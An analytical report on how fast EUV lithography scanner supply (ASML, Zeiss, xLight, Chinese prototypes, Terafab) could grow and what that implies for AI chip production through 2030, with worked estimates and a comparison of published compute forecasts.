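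xLight also expects sharper patterns from polarised light, whose waves all vibrate in a chosen direction. Kelez gives a smallest feature of 6.8 nanometres, compared with 9.5 today. With High-NA optics that implies a k₁ of 0.28, close to the physical limit of 0.25, so the figure is possible in principle but optimistic for production. The company also talks of wavelengths as short as 2 nanometres, according to Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*. Those would not work in existing scanners, whose mirrors reflect only a narrow band around 13.5 nanometres. A shorter wavelength would require an entirely new scanner.

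Research laboratories have run free-electron lasers for many years, so the physics behind xLight's approach is more certain than Substrate's. xLight has yet to show the reliability a fab needs. A fault in a shared laser would stop ten scanners at once, so a chipmaker would probably want a spare. The accelerator also needs an underground vault and beam pipes to each scanner, so it suits new sites much better than existing fabs.

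In June 2026 xLight signed a final $150 million award from the US government to build and demonstrate its first laser (xLight, 2026), and it was in talks to raise another $350 million. It expected a prototype to operate in 2028, according to *xLight lands $40M for novel EUV source* (2025), and Kelez's schedule puts the first wafer around 2030. One laser that raises the output of ten scanners by 35% adds as much output as 3.5 more scanners, so three lasers would add the equivalent of about ten. If the schedule holds, that could happen around 2032. The lasers would not increase the number of scanners, because each scanner would still need mirrors, stages and assembly.

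### Electron beams and self-assembly

An electron beam can draw a pattern directly on the wafer without a mask and with excellent resolution, but it is far too slow. A low-NA scanner exposes one layer on a whole wafer in 16 seconds. The 262,000-beam machines that write EUV masks take about ten hours per mask. If beam current limited its speed, such a machine would need about two days to write one layer on a wafer, because the wafer has five times the area of a mask pattern. If the amount of detail limited its speed, it would need about five weeks, because a wafer holds about 80 copies of the pattern.

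The Dutch company Mapper tried to close this gap with a multi-beam writer for wafers, but it went bankrupt in 2018 and ASML bought its patents. Russian developers now claim their planned machine could write a wafer in five minutes, according to TechRadar's *Russian startup claims five-minute wafer production*. They have built and tested the electron source but not a complete machine, and they expect a prototype in three years. That speed would be 12 wafers an hour, about a tenth of what a new EUV scanner achieves in a fab.

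Directed self-assembly uses plastics whose molecules consist of two parts that repel each other. When a fab heats a film of the plastic, the parts separate into regular stripes or dots around 10 to 20 nanometres apart. A guide pattern, printed beforehand by a scanner, determines where they form. Intel has studied the method as a way to smooth rough EUV lines, which would let the scanner use a lower dose and expose more wafers an hour. The method works best on regular patterns, and misplaced and broken stripes have kept it out of volume production for more than a decade. But it needs no new kind of scanner, so a chipmaker that solved the defect problem could introduce it with a new node in the early 2030s.

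### China's EUV prototype

Potkin's report, citing two people with knowledge of the project, described an EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's scanners and finished it in early 2025. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced working chips at the time of the report. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers. The builders took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, including components from Nikon and Canon. These sources can help with a single prototype but cannot supply a production line for scanners.

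The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) and some other later accounts describe the 2028 goal as mass production, which is a much stronger claim. AMD and IBM made their test chip 11 years before EUV chips went on sale. If China made its first chips in 2030 and took half that time to reach volume production, it would get there around 2035 or 2036.

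Public information had changed little by late 2026. In August, the headline of James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) still described the prototype as having made no chips. In October, the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV tools but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

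More is known about Chinese light sources, which several groups are developing separately. In October the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype with a claimed 90% of its parts made in China. Its product page lists more than 15 watts of EUV light from a 1,000-watt laser and over 100 hours of continuous operation, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*. Company staff expect mass production in three to five years. A group in Harbin uses an electric discharge as well as a laser to make the plasma that emits the light. Asia Times cites Chinese media reports of about 100 watts. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* compares China's discharge source to 15-year-old Western technology and describes it as one-twentieth as powerful as current sources.

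The earlier NXE:3800E example roughly shows what these sources could do in an otherwise perfect scanner at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. The last column assumes slightly worse mirrors.

| EUV source | Wafers per hour, 70% mirrors | Wafers per hour, 65% mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| 15 W (Langdao) | 13 | 6 |
| 100 W (Harbin, as reported) | 77 | 40 |
| 500 W (ASML) | 230 | 148 |

ASML raised its source's power from about 10 watts to 250 in four years, so Langdao's timeline of three to five years is not absurd for the source alone. But Langdao has not said where it measured the 15 watts. If it measured them before the collector mirror, the source would deliver less.

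Optics are probably the harder problem. Potkin's sources named them as the main reason the prototype lags behind ASML's machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's leading DUV scanner relies on lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. EUV mirrors are much harder to make than those lenses.

UBS analysts put Chinese lithography at roughly the stage ASML had reached in 2004 and expect no viable EUV alternative within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Korean experts quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, agree. They suspect that China publicises prototypes partly to weaken the case for export controls and to attract funding. This suspicion is a reason to discount Langdao's announcement, but it hardly applies to the Shenzhen machine,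 which China kept secret. Outsiders have underestimated the programme before. In April 2025 Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, when the Shenzhen machine was already producing light.

Chinese scanners could matter inside China well before they affect the world total. Ten machines that each exposed 40 wafers an hour and ran 90% of the time could support about 13,000 wafers a month, with 20 EUV exposures per wafer. That would be valuable to Huawei, which has no other access to EUV. Matching ten NXE:3800Es would take about 29 such machines, so the mid-2030s is a reasonable earliest date for output on that scale, even if the first chips appear in 2030.

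Chinese immersion scanners could have an effect sooner. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun making them and plans about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. They still need testing and fall far short of ASML's models. If they eventually worked well enough to replace 20 ASML machines a year, ASML could sell those 20 elsewhere. If four immersion exposures were needed to replace each EUV exposure, those 20 ASML machines could do the work of seven or eight new low-NA EUV scanners.

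## How fast toolmaking could grow if demand were far higher

Rival machines and multipatterning can replace few of ASML's scanners this decade, so growth beyond the announced plans has to come mainly from toolmakers themselves. AI might become so useful that price hardly limits how many chips buyers want, a situation known as takeoff demand. Toolmakers would then have plenty of money, and their output would depend on how long it takes to put up buildings, make specialised machines and train people.

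### What each tier could add, and when

Each tier of the supply chain can first increase output from its existing buildings. After that, it needs new buildings and staff, which take years to add. The table combines the lags from earlier sections with rough estimates where companies publish no figures.

| Tier | More output from existing buildings | New buildings and trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Under a year, if the cleanroom has space | 2–3 years |
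| Scanner assembly (ASML) | Up to 2 years | 3 years from groundbreaking, about 5 with permits |
| Mirrors (Zeiss) | 1–2 years | 4 years or more, plus about a year to make the first mirrors |
| Drive lasers (Trumpf) | Under a year | About 2 years |
| Small specialist parts | Months | 1–3 years |

Even unlimited money could barely raise ASML's output in 2027, because Zeiss had to start most of the mirrors for that year's scanners in 2026. Money could raise output more in 2028. ASML's existing halls have room for roughly 128 low-NA scanners a year if assembly gets as fast as planned, and Zeiss could run more shifts and buy more measuring machines. ASML would gain little if it also stopped making High-NA scanners. Dropping five a year might free enough optics capacity for 15 low-NA scanners, but those five do the work of 11 or 12 low-NA scanners on the finest layers. The existing buildings can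 therefore probably produce at most around 130 low-NA scanners a year, twice the output of 2026.

New buildings could raise that limit much further, but only if there were enough people to work in them. Filling ASML's second Eindhoven campus would take 20,000 people, equal to nearly half its current workforce of more than 44,500, according to Hsiao's *ASML chooses Netherlands for major expansion after warning it could build abroad* (2026). With takeoff demand, ASML could build all phases of the campus at once, and staffing would then limit growth more than buildings would.

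If each new technician takes up half a year of an experienced colleague's time, a company that spends a tenth of its experienced staff's time on teaching can grow by 20% a year and double in just under four years. That rate is close to the 17% a year that Zeiss SMT has managed before. If the company spends a fifth of their time on teaching, it can double in about two years, but it makes fewer scanners at first because its best people are teaching.

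Redesigning the machine takes longest. The light source in ASML's 2010 prototype produced one watt, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, and it took until 2018 to reach the 250 watts that made volume production practical. The delay remains even when customers agree on a change. In September 2026 Samsung and TSMC joined Intel in backing a change to High-NA technology, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). That change appears to be the move to larger masks, which ASML plans for 2033.

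ASML could introduce a new production method sooner than a new machine, because chipmakers would have less to requalify. For example, it plans to build the same scanner in a different sequence in its "flow factory".

### Why a jump in demand travels slowly

Demand from AI companies reaches toolmakers indirectly. AI companies rent or buy computers, computer makers order chips, chipmakers order scanners from ASML, and ASML orders mirrors. Patel says that each company in this chain builds somewhat less than its customer wants, and in some cases only half as much, because it doubts the demand forecast.

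Small doubts about future demand compound at each step of the supply chain. Suppose AI companies expect to need another 100 gigawatts of chips, and each supplier plans for 80% of the growth its customer predicts. Nvidia then plans for 80 gigawatts, TSMC for 64, ASML for 51, Zeiss for 41 and Zeiss's own suppliers for 33. If each halved the forecast instead, Zeiss's suppliers would plan for only 3.

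Customers' public requests to chipmakers can also be modest. Van Gerven reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has encouraged TSMC to double its leading-edge capacity over the next decade, which is growth of only 7% a year.

Suppliers have good reasons to doubt their customers' forecasts. If a forecast proves too high, the supplier is left with an empty building and the customer loses nothing. Buyers also exaggerate their needs during a shortage to get a larger share. ASML said it was "preparing for cyclicality" when it made its 2022 plan for 90 scanners a year, according to Evertiq. A supplier that had built all the capacity needed for 90 a year would have left more than half of it idle in 2024 and 2025.

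A simple rule shows how strongly this fear can hold back investment. Suppose a supplier earns €1 on each unit of new capacity that customers use and loses €3 on each unit that stays empty. Expanding pays only if:

probability of use × €1 > (1 − probability of use) × €3

Building more capacity is rational for the supplier only if demand is more than 75% likely to last. At 60%, the supplier would refuse to build, even though the extra capacity would probably be needed.

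Delays also accumulate when each tier of the supply chain waits for firm orders from the one above. If TSMC takes a year to commit, ASML another year and Zeiss another, work on a new mirror hall begins three years after demand rose. If all three commit together, expansion has to wait only for the slowest construction project. A large buyer or a government could therefore speed up growth by guaranteeing purchases at every tier at once, even if each building took just as long to construct.

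Some companies in the supply chain are already less doubtful about future demand, since ASML began preparing to produce 110 scanners in 2028 before it had all the orders.

### Why a $50 billion data centre has not bought more scanners

Patel estimates that the scanners needed to make one gigawatt of AI chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre that uses those chips costs roughly $50 billion. The same scanners can make another gigawatt of chips every year, so if they work for ten years, $1.2 billion of scanners supports about $500 billion of data centres.

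Little of this money reaches the companies that would have to expand. The third row of the table assumes a price of $20,000 for each of the 61,000 logic wafers that Patel counts per gigawatt. The last row spreads the cost of the scanners over ten years.

| Payment | Amount per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| AI company renting the computers | $10–13 billion a year |
| Owner building the data centre | $50 billion |
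| Chip designers buying logic wafers | About $1.2 billion |
| Chipmakers buying scanners | About $0.12 billion |

A chipmaker decides whether to buy a scanner based on its wafer revenue, which is smaller than the value of the data centre that uses the chips, and ASML earns even less from the scanner. Buyers at the top of the supply chain could easily pay more, since doubling scanner prices would raise the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity by about a quarter of one percent. But higher prices would lead to more scanners only if ASML and its suppliers spent the extra money on expansion.

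ASML has charged less than it could. Patel says the company has never raised the price of a scanner by more than its capabilities improved, and calls ASML one of the most generous companies in the world. An EUV scanner cost about $150 million at first, and he expects the price to reach $400 million by 2028. Charging less helps protect ASML's monopoly because it gives customers less reason to fund a competitor, as chipmakers once funded ASML.

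This policy is changing. ASML's finance chief, Dassen, said on the July call transcribed by Benzinga that current conditions gave the company more flexibility on pricing, although long order lead times would delay the effect. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* that TSMC, ASML's largest customer, has objected.

Higher prices alone would probably not speed up expansion much, because ASML isn't short of money. It held €7.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, after spending about €1.1 billion on its own shares in a single quarter. Some of that money could have paid for earlier work on new halls. ASML evidently judged the demand too uncertain, or thought money would not remove the real constraints.

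Prepayments make expansion less risky for the supplier. According to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*, customers began to back orders with down payments in the second quarter of 2026, which gave ASML the confidence to expand. In the earlier example, a deposit that cut the loss on an empty unit from €3 to €1 would lower the probability of demand needed to justify building from 75% to 50%, so the supplier would build at 60%.

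ASML's loans and advance payments to Zeiss come to about €3.1 billion, or 7% of the cost of one gigawatt of AI data center capacity. An AI company could finance a second set of mirror-making halls for Zeiss and leave them empty for years without adding much to its total spending. No AI company has announced such a deal.

A large order can secure scanners for the buyer without necessarily increasing total output. In early 2026 the memory maker SK Hynix ordered about $8 billion of EUV scanners for delivery by the end of 2027, partly to secure priority with ASML, according to TechInsights' *SK Hynix's $8 Billion Bet* (2026). At $290 million each, that is about 28 machines, or almost a fifth of the low-NA scanners ASML plans to ship in 2026 and 2027. Because ASML could add little capacity in that time, most of those scanners would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

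### Terafab

Terafab is an AI chip buyer's attempt to bypass the cautious chipmakers. Elon Musk announced it in March 2026 as a factory in Texas for logic, memory and packaging, with an initial investment of $20 billion. SpaceX has since filed plans for a $55 billion plant that could grow to $119 billion, and Intel will contribute its 14A process, according to Tom's Hardware. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, names Intel's earlier 18A process instead.

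In late 2026 Terafab told ASML that it might need up to 100 EUV scanners by 2030. At $400 million each, they would cost $40 billion, among the largest equipment orders in the history of chipmaking. *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机* (张, 2026) attributes this to The Information and also cites a Nikkei report that Terafab wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic.

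The scanner request roughly matches the wafer target. With 20 EUV exposures on each logic wafer and five on each memory wafer, a million wafers a month would require 114 million exposures a year. That would take about 124 new NXE:3800E scanners, each making 922,000 useful exposures a year. Faster scanners would bring the number closer to 100.

Neither figure is enough for Terafab's stated goal of 1,000 gigawatts of AI computing capacity a year. By Patel's ratios, 300,000 logic wafers a month would supply about 59 gigawatts a year, and 700,000 memory wafers a month would supply about 49. More efficient chips would not raise these totals, because capacity is measured here by the power the chips draw. Reaching the goal would take about 20 times as many wafers as the target for 2032.

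ASML has included hardly any of Musk's potential order for 100 machines in its internal forecasts because it considers his plans too aggressive, according to 快科技's *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026). However, Dassen had said in July that ASML's expansion for 2027 and 2028 took Terafab into account, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*. These reports can both be true if the July plan allowed for a few early machines and most of the 100 would come in 2029 and 2030.

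Events so far support ASML's caution. It was due to deliver Terafab's first EUV scanner at the end of 2026 but postponed delivery to early 2027 because the customer's test line was not ready. An October report had put delivery in mid-2027 and warned that the machine could sit idle for some time (Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*). Terafab aims to begin volume production in the second half of 2028, although even experienced chipmakers usually need three to five years to build an advanced fab. Tesla is already discussing having Intel make its next AI chip as a fallback.

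Musk says ASML and other toolmakers will speed up deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. If ASML delivered the 100 scanners evenly from 2028 to 2030 and continued to make 110 a year, Terafab would take 30% of ASML's output. Unless ASML expanded further, TSMC, Samsung and the other customers would have to wait.

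A large deposit would give ASML a reason to expand. A 20% deposit on Terafab's scanners would be $8 billion, more than twice what ASML has lent and advanced to Zeiss. Terafab has set aside $16.8 billion for its Texas site, less than half of what the scanners alone would cost. It also has to buy other equipment, and its staff have asked Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam for prices and delivery times, according to TrendForce. No report mentions a deposit. Without one, ASML would bear most of the loss if it built capacity for Terafab and the project failed.

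### What takeoff writers expect of chip production

Writers on AI takeoff, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, disagree about how much the need for physical production would slow it. Forethought, an organisation that researches the transition to advanced AI, published two relevant papers in 2025.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops. AI could improve its own software, improve chip technology by doing the research now done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, or help produce more chips by building and running factories. According to the paper, AI is likely to automate the software loop first and chip production last, because production also needs physical work by robots or people. An AI takeoff could therefore raise demand suddenly, through software progress alone, while scanner makers still depended on human technicians.

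*The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI-directed human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully robotic factories could then double about once a year. If the tenfold rise took five years, output would grow 58% a year, almost twice the 30% ASML has planned.

These estimates cover industry in general, and industry as a whole can grow faster than its slowest supply chain for a long time. Steel frames, motors and ordinary robots are much easier to copy than EUV mirrors. An economy whose robot factories doubled every year might still be short of advanced chips, and its robots would need chips too. But it would also have far more resources to spend on its worst bottleneck, so today's lags are a poor guide to what would happen after full automation.

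### How much AI could shorten the lags

AI could help most quickly in existing buildings. Much of a scanner's assembly time goes into testing, and software that finds the cause of a fault in an hour instead of a week would free the cabin sooner. AI could also make mirror polishing more precise. If each ion-beam pass removed 95% of a mirror's remaining error instead of 80%, a mirror that started 5 nanometres off would need two passes instead of three to get below 0.05 nanometres. Skipping a pass would also free time on the measuring machines.

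An AI system that watched technicians work and explained each step could ease the shortage of trained staff by taking over some of the teaching. If it halved the time experienced staff spend on each newcomer, the company in the earlier example could grow by 40% a year without its experienced staff teaching more. Engineers could also use AI to design parts that are easier to make, and robots could eventually do some of the assembly.

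ASML led a funding round for the French AI company Mistral in 2025, took a stake of about 11%, and plans to use AI for software precision, speed and product development, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q3 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The investment and plans give little indication of how much faster ASML will build scanners.

One of several obstacles to faster toolmaking is that companies have rarely recorded what their experienced technicians know in a form that AI could learn from. These technicians know, for example, how a good joint feels or which faint noise means trouble. Records from Zeiss's measuring machines and ASML's installed scanners may partly substitute for this knowledge.

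Some physical processes also take a fixed amount of time. A 1,500-hour endurance test lasts two months however quickly a computer analyses the results, and running ten machines for 150 hours each would not reveal a part that fails after 1,000 hours. Qualification is slow for the same reason. Each exposure and its surrounding steps take 1 to 1.5 days, so a wafer with 70 exposures spends 70 to 105 days in the fab. A chipmaker that wants to check a change on finished chips therefore waits about three months for each attempt.

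How much time AI saves on a new building depends on which stages it can speed up. This invented example breaks down a four-year project to build a mirror hall. In the second case, AI speeds up planning, machine design and training. In the third, robots also speed up the physical work.

| Stage | Today (months) | AI without robots (months) | AI with capable robots (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 12 | 6 | 6 |
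| Construction | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Making and installing machines | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Training and qualification | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 37 | 24 |

Without robots, the total time falls by less than a quarter, because construction takes as long as before. Halving it would also require faster construction. AI might shorten the wait before construction much more, because suppliers would have less reason to doubt their customers' forecasts if AI's economic value became obvious.

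### A model with four tiers

A small model combines these delays. Each tier starts at a capacity of 100, the most it can produce in its existing buildings. In year 0 demand jumps to 1,000 and stays there. The companies in each tier wait until they trust the new demand, then repeatedly double their capacity by building and hiring until it reaches 1,000. The waiting times are guesses. The doubling time for mirrors roughly matches Zeiss's past growth in staff, and the one for scanner assembly implies growth of 26% a year, slightly below ASML's current plans.

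| Tier | Wait (years) | Time to double (years) | Reaches 200 | Reaches 400 | Reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 0 | 2 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
| Scanner assembly | 1 | 3 | Year 4 | Year 7 | Year 13 |
| Mirrors | 2 | 4 | Year 6 | Year 10 | Year 18 |
| Suppliers of the mirror maker | 3 | 2 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 11 |

Usable output in any year equals the capacity of the lowest tier:

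| Year | Lags as they are | No waiting | Only the mirrors' doubling time halved | All lags halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 6 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 7 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| 8 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| 9 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 14 | 800 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
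| 18 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With today's lags, scanner output takes six years to double and 18 to grow tenfold. Halving every lag would cut these times to three and nine years. This would not increase the number of scanners built in the first three years, but it would raise the total by 40% over five years and almost triple it over ten. Using AI to speed up toolmaking would therefore affect a forecast for the late 2030s much more than one for 2030.

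If only the slowest tier sped up, with mirror capacity doubling every two years instead of every four, output would first double in year 5 instead of year 6, because the mirror maker's own suppliers would then limit output. Speeding up every tier except mirrors would not make output grow any faster.

The model is too pessimistic in two ways. A company with guaranteed orders could start several halls at once and more than double its capacity in a single round, if it could find and train the staff. The model also leaves out faster scanners, which would raise wafer output without adding machines. But it is too optimistic about timing, because it leaves out the year or more between finishing a mirror and using it to expose production wafers.

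The size of the jump in demand hardly affects output at first. With today's lags, a fourfold rise would lead to the same output until year 14 as a larger one, because the tiers could not build any faster for the larger market.

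## Estimating the maximum growth of leading-edge wafer capacity

The size of the scanner fleet at the end of a year follows from its size at the start:

scanners at end of year = scanners at start of year + shipments − retirements

Chipmakers had about 300 low-NA scanners at the end of 2025. If ASML ships as many as it had planned or was studying in July, and chipmakers retire none, the fleet will almost double in three years.

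| Year | Scanners at start | Shipped | Scanners at end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300 | 65 | 365 | 22% |
| 2027 | 365 | 85 | 450 | 23% |
| 2028 | 450 | 110 | 560 | 24% |

Starting from the 307 scanners that ASML had sold, instead of 300, would lower each growth rate by less than one percentage point.

Faster new scanners add to this growth. Suppose the average scanner had a specified throughput of 160 wafers an hour at the end of 2025. New scanners average 209 in 2026, 233 in 2027 and 245 in 2028, and upgrades speed up the existing fleet by 2% a year. The fleet's total specified throughput then grows by 30% in 2026 and by 34% in each of the next two years. Wafer capacity grows more slowly because each new node requires more EUV exposures per wafer.

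### How fleet growth approaches shipment growth

If shipments grow at a steady rate r and no scanners retire, this year's fleet growth g determines next year's:

next year's fleet growth = g × (1 + r) ÷ (1 + g)

Next year's shipments are larger by a factor of 1 + r, but they are added to a fleet that is larger by a factor of 1 + g. Fleet growth therefore rises when it is below r, falls when it is above r, and settles at r.

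If scanner shipments grow by 30% a year (r = 30%), fleet growth approaches 30% slowly, rising from 22% in 2026 to 26% in 2030 and 29% in 2035. By 2035, ASML would have to ship almost 700 scanners a year, more than ten times its 2026 output. A fleet that grows by 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years, compared with every 3.2 to 3.5 years at 22% to 24% growth.

By the same rule, if ASML's shipments stayed at 110 scanners a year after 2028, fleet growth would fall from 24% to 20% in 2029 and 16% in 2030.

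### Low, planned and high cases to 2030

Any forecast for 2029 and 2030 requires an assumption about how many scanners ASML will ship. Morningstar models high-single-digit sales growth in both years, and a bear case in which sales stop growing after the 2026–2028 expansion.

| Case | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Fleet at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 65 | 80 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 700 |
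| Planned | 65 | 85 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 810 |
| High | 65 | 85 | 122 | 135 | 165 | 872 |

In the low case, ASML achieves only part of its planned increases, and demand then stalls, as in Morningstar's bear case. Chipmakers also retire ten of their oldest scanners a year from 2028, which they would be unlikely to do during a shortage. The planned case follows ASML's figures to 2028 and then grows at about Morningstar's rate. In the high case, ASML ships a dozen extra scanners in 2028, fills its existing halls in 2029 and gets about 30 more scanners from its new Eindhoven campus in 2030. Zeiss would have to supply mirrors for all of them, so this is probably close to the most that ASML could build by then, even if buyers offered to pay more.

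Converting these fleets into wafers also requires assumptions about scanner throughput and the number of EUV exposures per wafer. The estimate assumes that new scanners average 260 wafers an hour in 2029 and 270 in 2030, and that upgrades add nothing to throughput in the low case, 2% a year in the planned case and 4% a year in the high case. It also assumes that exposures per wafer rise over the five years by 40% in the low case, 30% in the planned case and 15% in the high case. The 30% rise is roughly what would result if each 3-nanometre wafer needed five more exposures and each DRAM wafer two more.

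| Case | Number of scanners, 2025 to 2030 | Average speed | EUV exposures per wafer | Wafer capacity | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | × 2.3 | × 1.34 | × 1.40 | × 2.2 | 17% |
| Planned | × 2.7 | × 1.42 | × 1.30 | × 2.9 | 24% |
| High | × 2.9 | × 1.50 | × 1.15 | × 3.8 | 31% |

In the planned case, leading-edge wafer capacity grows by about 24% a year, only slightly faster than the number of scanners. Scanners get faster, but wafers also need more exposures. These effects nearly cancel out, so a forecast that ignores both can still be close.

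The number of scanners explains less than half of the gap between the low and high cases. The rest comes from upgrades and exposure counts, and companies publish much less about these. Better data on how many EUV exposures a 2-nanometre or 1.4-nanometre wafer takes would narrow the range more than a more exact count of ASML's shipments.

Software could supply part of the gain that the high case assumes for upgrades. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites an industry analysis that links AI in fab operations to 3–5% higher equipment throughput in selected uses. If EUV scanners improved that much, a fleet of 560 would get a one-time gain equivalent to adding 17 to 28 machines.

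The cases leave out High-NA scanners. If ASML shipped ten a year from 2028 to 2030 and each did the work of two low-NA machines, they would add the equivalent of 60 low-NA scanners, or 7% of the planned fleet in 2030. Retiring all 55 scanners sold by 2019 would shrink the planned 2030 fleet by 7% but reduce its throughput by only 4%, because the oldest machines are the slowest.

All three cases also assume that chipmakers have space in a finished building and enough other equipment for each scanner. If a lack of floor space limits some chipmakers in 2027, wafer output could catch up in 2028.

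### Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year

The best-known estimate comes from Patel in March 2026. He started with the 250 to 300 EUV scanners already in fabs and added 70 for 2026 and 80 for 2027, rising to 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700 by the end of the decade. At his ratio of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, that is enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. He noted that this would require using every scanner only for AI, and he did not include improvements in throughput.

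Patel expected ASML's output to rise only slightly above 100 scanners a year by the end of the decade, even with very aggressive expansion. ASML's July plans exceed that, so part of the estimate is out of date. The table updates his figure one step at a time, using the planned case.

| Step | AI chips per year in 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|
| Patel's estimate: 700 scanners, 3.5 per gigawatt | 200 |
| 810 scanners instead of 700 | 231 |
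| Average scanner 42% faster than in 2025 | 328 |
| 30% more EUV exposures for each gigawatt | 252 |
| Average fleet during 2030 instead of the year-end fleet | 226 |
| Half of all exposures used for AI | 113 |

After the first five steps, the theoretical ceiling is only 13% above Patel's, because his omissions largely offset each other. The last step, AI's share of the fleet, matters far more. That share was roughly a quarter in 2026. The 2030 share depends on what phone and PC makers are still willing to pay for, so the figure of half is a guess.

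Patel compared AI companies' goals with the ceiling. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, or 52 a year. Patel considered this reasonable because it would take about a quarter of 200 gigawatts, similar to the share of Nvidia's Blackwell chips he expected OpenAI to get in 2026. But it would take almost half of 113 gigawatts. Elon Musk's goal of putting 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029 looks much less realistic, because at Patel's ratio it would take 350 scanners, or more than 60% of the planned fleet at the end of 2028.

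### Other published forecasts

Haubert (2026), in *The Binding Constraint*, summarises a much lower estimate from Enverus, an energy data company. Its analysts expect the world to make 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. They put AI's share of EUV exposures at 20% to 25% in 2025 and about 30% in 2030, so most of the growth comes from new scanners. That share is plausible if other buyers keep their capacity, but the 25-gigawatt estimate is hard to reconcile with it. In the planned case, 30% of the exposures made in 2030 would supply about 68 gigawatts. For them to supply only 25, each gigawatt would have to take more than 7 million exposures, over three times Patel's figure. Patel also expected about 20 gigawatts of new AI data centre capacity in the United States alone in 2026. Enverus may be counting only the power of the chips, but that would explain only part of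 the gap.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written as background for a scenario about Europe's position in AI, estimates total AI capacity rather than annual production. It forecasts that world capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031, with annual growth slowing from a factor of 2.2 to 1.25, mainly because of EUV. As a check, it assumes about 700 scanners by 2031 and calculates that they could make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards if all their capacity went to AI, or 390 to 430 if half did. Applying Patel's ratio to ASML's later plans, with 140 scanners added in 2031, gives about 1,000 gigawatts over the same years.

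The forecast assumes a stronger slowdown than the scanners alone would require. If the total grows by a factor of 1.25 in the last year and reaches 370 gigawatts, the industry adds about 74 gigawatts that year. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, this takes 260 of the 700 scanners. EUV would limit growth to that level only if other products used more than 60% of the fleet. The forecast also mentions memory and packaging as possible limits, which could explain the rest of the slowdown.

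An older forecast, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), accompanies the scenario *AI 2027*. It predicts that the world's AI compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 a year, and a larger total area of AI chips contributes a factor of 1.65. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not wafers, determine the growth in area.

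Dean reasoned that AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre wafers in 2023, and that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of that capacity by 2027. Doubling twice from 3% gives 12% in 2025, which matches Epoch AI's later estimate. But the SemiAnalysis figures for 3 nanometres imply that AI's share of the two nodes would be about 35% in 2026 and 52% in 2027, partly because those figures also count host processors and network chips. Wafers therefore became scarce earlier than Dean expected. He thought that wafer supply would slow growth in chip production to a factor of about 1.25 after 2027, almost exactly the growth in wafer capacity in the planned case.

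| Forecast | What it measures | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | World total at end of 2027 | 100 million H100-equivalents, drawing 62 GW | Packaging and memory |
| Patel, March 2026 | Yearly output in 2030 | At most 200 GW | EUV scanners |
| Haubert, June 2026 | Yearly output in 2030 | 25 GW (18 to 35) | Packaging first, then EUV |
| Europe 2031 | World total in 2031 | About 370 GW | Mainly EUV |

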